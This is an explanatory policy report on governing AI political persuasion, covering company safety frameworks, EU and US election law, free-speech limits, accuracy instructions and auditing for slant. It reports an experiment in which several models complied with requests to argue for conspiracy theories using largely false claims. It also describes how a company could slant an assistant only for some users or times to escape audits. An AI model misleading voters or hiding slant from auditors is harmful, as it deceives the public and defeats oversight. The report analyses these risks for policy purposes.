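OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list of tracked risks to three and dropped persuasion. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through limits on political customers, investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. None of these measures commits OpenAI to delaying a model because it is too persuasive. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a problem for society and regulators.

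Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its list. Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause severe harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory. It also has a lower level that triggers earlier precautions for biological and similar weapons, but not for manipulation. Google DeepMind (2026) has since run experiments on how well models manipulate people and how readily they do it.

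Two features of the framework weaken it as a protection for elections. It requires safeguards against manipulation when Google offers a model to outsiders, but not when Google uses the model itself. Google can also consider whether a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. The leading public models are similarly persuasive, so several companies could each cite the others' releases to justify weaker safeguards. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for relying on the company's own judgement with little external accountability.

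European law has since brought persuasion back into OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with EU and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control. It defines capability levels for the other three but not for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring use after release. This is reasonable because the same paragraph can be harmless when a student uses it and part of a covert operation when a fake think tank does, and testing the model alone can't distinguish the two. However, monitoring customers doesn't prevent a company from slanting its own product.

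The framework's examples of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, also fit politics poorly, because a model could help decide an election without causing either. In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to a model's hacking ability, not to persuasion.

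### What companies let campaigns do

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* gives examples of what campaigns may and may not do.

| Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Drafting a speech or script for a person to deliver | Writing campaign emails, texts or posts at scale |
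| Summarising polls and research for staff | Deciding which voter should get which message |
| Planning events, budgets and compliance | Running a chatbot that talks to voters, donors or journalists |
| Brainstorming slogans for a person to use | Faking endorsements or letters from voters |

The ban on individualised messages applies even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt, so the ban may not be permanent. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) adds that the company won't run political advertisements on ChatGPT this election cycle.

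These rules cover most of the ways campaigns could use the kinds of conversations that persuaded people in experiments, but they bind only OpenAI's customers. In January 2024 the company banned a developer that had built a super PAC's chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

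A campaign could also choose a company with looser rules. Before the 2024 elections, Anthropic banned campaigning and lobbying. It now bans deceptive campaigns, and its tests treat "creating campaign content" as a legitimate request. In those tests, Anthropic gave its models 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or about one mistake in 600. The results show that the models follow Anthropic's policy, but the tests didn't measure whether that policy is strict enough.

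It isn't clear which approach does more to limit the power of money. A rich campaign that OpenAI turns away can hire engineers to run an open-weight model, while a small one may not be able to. A looser rule gives both the same tool, but the rich campaign can pay for more conversations. OpenAI may also grant approved partners exceptions to some of its rules. It gives national security work as an example, but it alone decides who gets an exception.

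### European rules written for advertisements

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and show who paid for them. Online advertisers need people's explicit consent to use their personal data for targeting, and may not profile people using sensitive data such as political opinions. In the three months before an election, companies may not sell political advertising to sponsors from outside the EU. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU because they considered the rules unworkable.

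A party's chatbot would probably count as political advertising, because the regulation covers messages that a political actor spreads by any means, including through its own staff. Labelling the chatbot would be easy, but inspecting its arguments would be harder. Journalists and regulators can examine an advertisement because its whole audience sees the same one, but a chatbot writes something new for each voter. To check it, a regulator would need the chatbot's instructions and a sample of its private conversations.

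The targeting rules are also hard to apply. If a voter tells the chatbot that she worries about attacks on her mosque, she has revealed her religion herself. It is unclear whether an argument that responds to her worry counts as using sensitive data to target her.

The regulation is even less suited to a general assistant. It can cover messages designed to influence a vote even when no politician is behind them, so it might apply to a company that deliberately slanted its assistant's answers. It wouldn't apply to an unintended slant, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a slant is deliberate.

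The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, but only under several conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
3. People take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

An openly partisan chatbot that used true facts would not meet the first condition. One that lied might, but a regulator would still have to show that it changed people's decisions, and researchers have struggled to show that even for whole influence operations.

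The Act also treats AI systems intended to influence votes as high-risk, which means their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027. They don't cover office tools whose output voters never see directly. They probably don't cover general assistants either, because companies don't offer those to influence votes, even though far more voters use them than use campaign chatbots.

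Companies that make the most capable models can sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act. The code gives companies a reason to study persuasion, but it lets them propose how much risk is acceptable.

### American rules on money and foreigners

US election law mostly regulates who pays. A super PAC has to report its donors and its spending, so the public can find out that it hired an AI texting company, but not what messages the chatbot sent voters. If a super PAC's donor is a nonprofit, the original source of the money may stay hidden.

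Federal law also requires certain mass communications, including telephone banks, to include a notice of who paid for them. It defines a telephone bank as more than 500 calls of an "identical or substantially similar nature" within 30 days. A campaign could argue that a chatbot's calls don't qualify because the chatbot makes different arguments to each voter. A regulator could reply that the chatbot follows the same instructions on every call.

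In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission decided that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under an existing law on automated calls, so campaigns generally need consent before using them to call mobile phones. The ruling doesn't apply to typed conversations.

Enforcement has also been weak. The Federal Election Commission needs four members to open investigations or impose fines. It fell below that number in spring 2025 and was still below it at the end of the year.

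A company that slanted its assistant to help a candidate might break the law if it arranged this with the campaign, because companies may not give candidates anything of value. If it acted alone, it could argue that it was acting like a newspaper endorsing a candidate. No court has settled the question.

OpenAI supports a Senate bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-made material about federal candidates. The bill targets fake audio and video, so it would do little about persuasive conversations in text.

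Foreign nationals may not spend money to influence any American election. In 2011 a federal court upheld this ban in *Bluman v. FEC* but interpreted it as leaving foreign nationals free to argue about issues. A foreign campaign against data centres could therefore be lawful under the ban, though other laws require some people who work for foreign governments to register. The ban also does little to deter operators in Russia or Iran, whom American prosecutors can rarely arrest. It mainly affects Americans who might take foreign money and companies that want to avoid handling it.

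The practical defence against foreign operators is to find and expose them, and the US government cut back much of that work in 2025. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. The federal cybersecurity agency cut its work on election disinformation, and in April the State Department closed the office that had replaced its Global Engagement Center. In August the director of national intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center. Officials defended several of these cuts by saying the work had led to censorship of Americans. Much of the work of exposing foreign operators now depends on AI companies.

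### The free-speech objection

The most direct way to stop rich donors from buying more persuasion would be to limit their spending on it. But in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on independent political spending. It called restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment". AI doesn't change that reasoning, since a super PAC that pays for chatbot conversations is still paying for political speech.

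Bans on deceptive content have also been hard to defend in court. California passed a law in 2024 against deceptive AI-made material about elections, but a federal judge struck it down in August 2025 for restricting political speech too broadly. American courts protect many false statements, partly because they don't trust the government to decide what is true.

There is a good argument for these decisions. Democracies depend on people changing their minds when they hear new facts, and most experiments on AI persuasion tested something close to that. An official with the power to ban persuasion for being too effective could use that power against the opposition. But this argument is weaker against rules that require speakers to identify themselves, because voters can still hear everything that is said. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules in *Buckley* and *Citizens United*.

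Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI may not protect voters much, however. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot was just as persuasive when it said it was an AI. People resisted ChatGPT more after reading that it favoured the opposing party, which suggests that a label naming the sponsor would protect voters more than one saying "this is a bot". Nobody has tested such a label on a campaign's chatbot.

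A law requiring assistants to be politically balanced might also face a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court held in 1974 that Florida couldn't force newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. AI companies may claim the same protection for their models' answers, but courts haven't decided whether those answers count as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at an early stage of a lawsuit.

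### Telling a model to be accurate

Engineers can try to build a model that won't mislead people, whoever is using it. Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. The prompts let the model invent evidence, except in the test of an instruction to be accurate.

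The table shows what happened when the researchers told models to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief, in points | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | 97% | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | 97% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | 85% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
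| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

Arguing for the truth had no clear advantage over arguing for a falsehood. GPT-4o lowered belief in the theories by 11 to 13 points when it argued against them, about as much as an unrestricted GPT-4o raised belief when it argued for them. Participants also rated the model that argued for a theory as more informative, and they trusted AI more afterward. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary GPT-4o complied with the task as often as the version without them.

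Instructing the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the harmful effect of its arguments for conspiracy theories by more than 60% and barely weakened its arguments against them. In 85% of conversations the model still argued for the theory, but it was only 64% as persuasive as it was without the instruction. In the other 15% it didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it, so belief fell by 14.4 points on average. The reported figures imply that somewhat more than half of the reduction in the harmful effect came from weaker arguments, and the rest from conversations in which the model didn't promote the theory.

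GPT-5.2 had no such instruction, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was asked to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. A company can therefore build a capable model that usually resists this kind of misuse. The other three models in the experiment mostly complied.

Two other results are encouraging. After a model corrected the false claims, participants in the first experiment believed the theory about six points less than they had at the start. But the model made the correction straight after the conversation and told people they had been misled, which a dishonest campaign wouldn't do. People were also reluctant to repeat what they had heard. The share who said they would post in support of a theory fell by about 24 percentage points after arguments against it, but rose by no more than nine points after arguments for it, whichever model made them.

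### Why accuracy isn't enough

A model can mislead people without saying anything false by picking out suspicious facts and leaving out the innocent explanation. A fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to object to. Costello and colleagues found that even the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 5 to 11.5 points, depending on the experiment.

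The instruction would probably do even less in ordinary politics. About 91% of the theories that participants named were false, so a model that had to be accurate soon had few true claims left to make. But there are plenty of facts on both sides of a debate over raising the minimum wage. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to stick to facts, and the chatbots still moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by about ten points. An accuracy rule would make a rich campaign's chatbot make fewer false claims, which matters because training and prompting for persuasion tend to make models less accurate, but it wouldn't stop the campaign from holding ten times as many conversations as its rival.

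OpenAI has a broader standard for ChatGPT, which it designs not to nudge users in a particular direction by concealing relevant facts or viewpoints. That is a sensible rule for an assistant that people consult for advice. A campaign's chatbot, like a lawyer in court, exists to argue one side, so it makes more sense to require it to be honest and state clearly whom it works for.

Anyone running an open-weight model can discard any of these rules. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that releasing a model's weights may let people remove its safeguards. Accuracy rules therefore work better on ordinary customers of commercial models than on professional influence operations.

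### Checking the company that sets the rules

Whoever controls a model can rewrite its safeguards. In its Model Spec, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for manipulation at scale or for "eroding participation in civic processes". OpenAI rewrote much of the document in October 2026 and, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the new version rests on five values, including human agency. The promises about manipulation and civic participation are unchanged, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, but OpenAI can still withdraw them because they are its own commitments.

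Company controls are better at stopping employees than leaders. Google DeepMind relies on background checks and access restrictions to prevent insiders from misusing models for manipulation. These measures might stop an engineer from secretly adding a political instruction, but not a chief executive who orders the same change openly within the company.

Publishing system prompts, as xAI has done since 2025, lets outsiders check them for political instructions. This is useful only if the company actually runs the published prompt, and the prompt does not show slant from training or from the choice of sources. Outside auditors can instead test a model's answers by making matching requests from each political side, such as an essay for and an essay against the same policy, and comparing the results.

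Anthropic has published the method and questions for its political bias test so that anyone can repeat it. It is also working with three outside organisations, including a free-speech think tank, on a wider review of how its models handle political conversations. OpenAI runs its own political bias test.

Auditors can detect a steady lean fairly easily. They would need about 4,900 independent answers, by a standard sample-size calculation, to distinguish a model that favours one side 52% of the time from a balanced one. A lean that appears only in certain conditions is much harder to find. Auditors who asked only direct political questions could have missed the assistant's passing remarks in Velez and colleagues' field experiment. A company could also slant answers only for users in one state, or only in October.

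Auditors would therefore need to test the live product repeatedly, from accounts that look like ordinary users', and to see the company's prompts and training records. OpenAI has started to allow some access of this kind. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. Similar access could let auditors look for political slant.

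A company whose owner wants to use its model for politics is the least likely to voluntarily give auditors access to it. A law could make audits compulsory, but then the government would influence the choice of auditors and help decide what counts as neutral, as the Trump administration already does for the models that federal agencies buy. Auditors would be harder to capture if they came from rival political camps and published their tests, so that each side could check the other's work.
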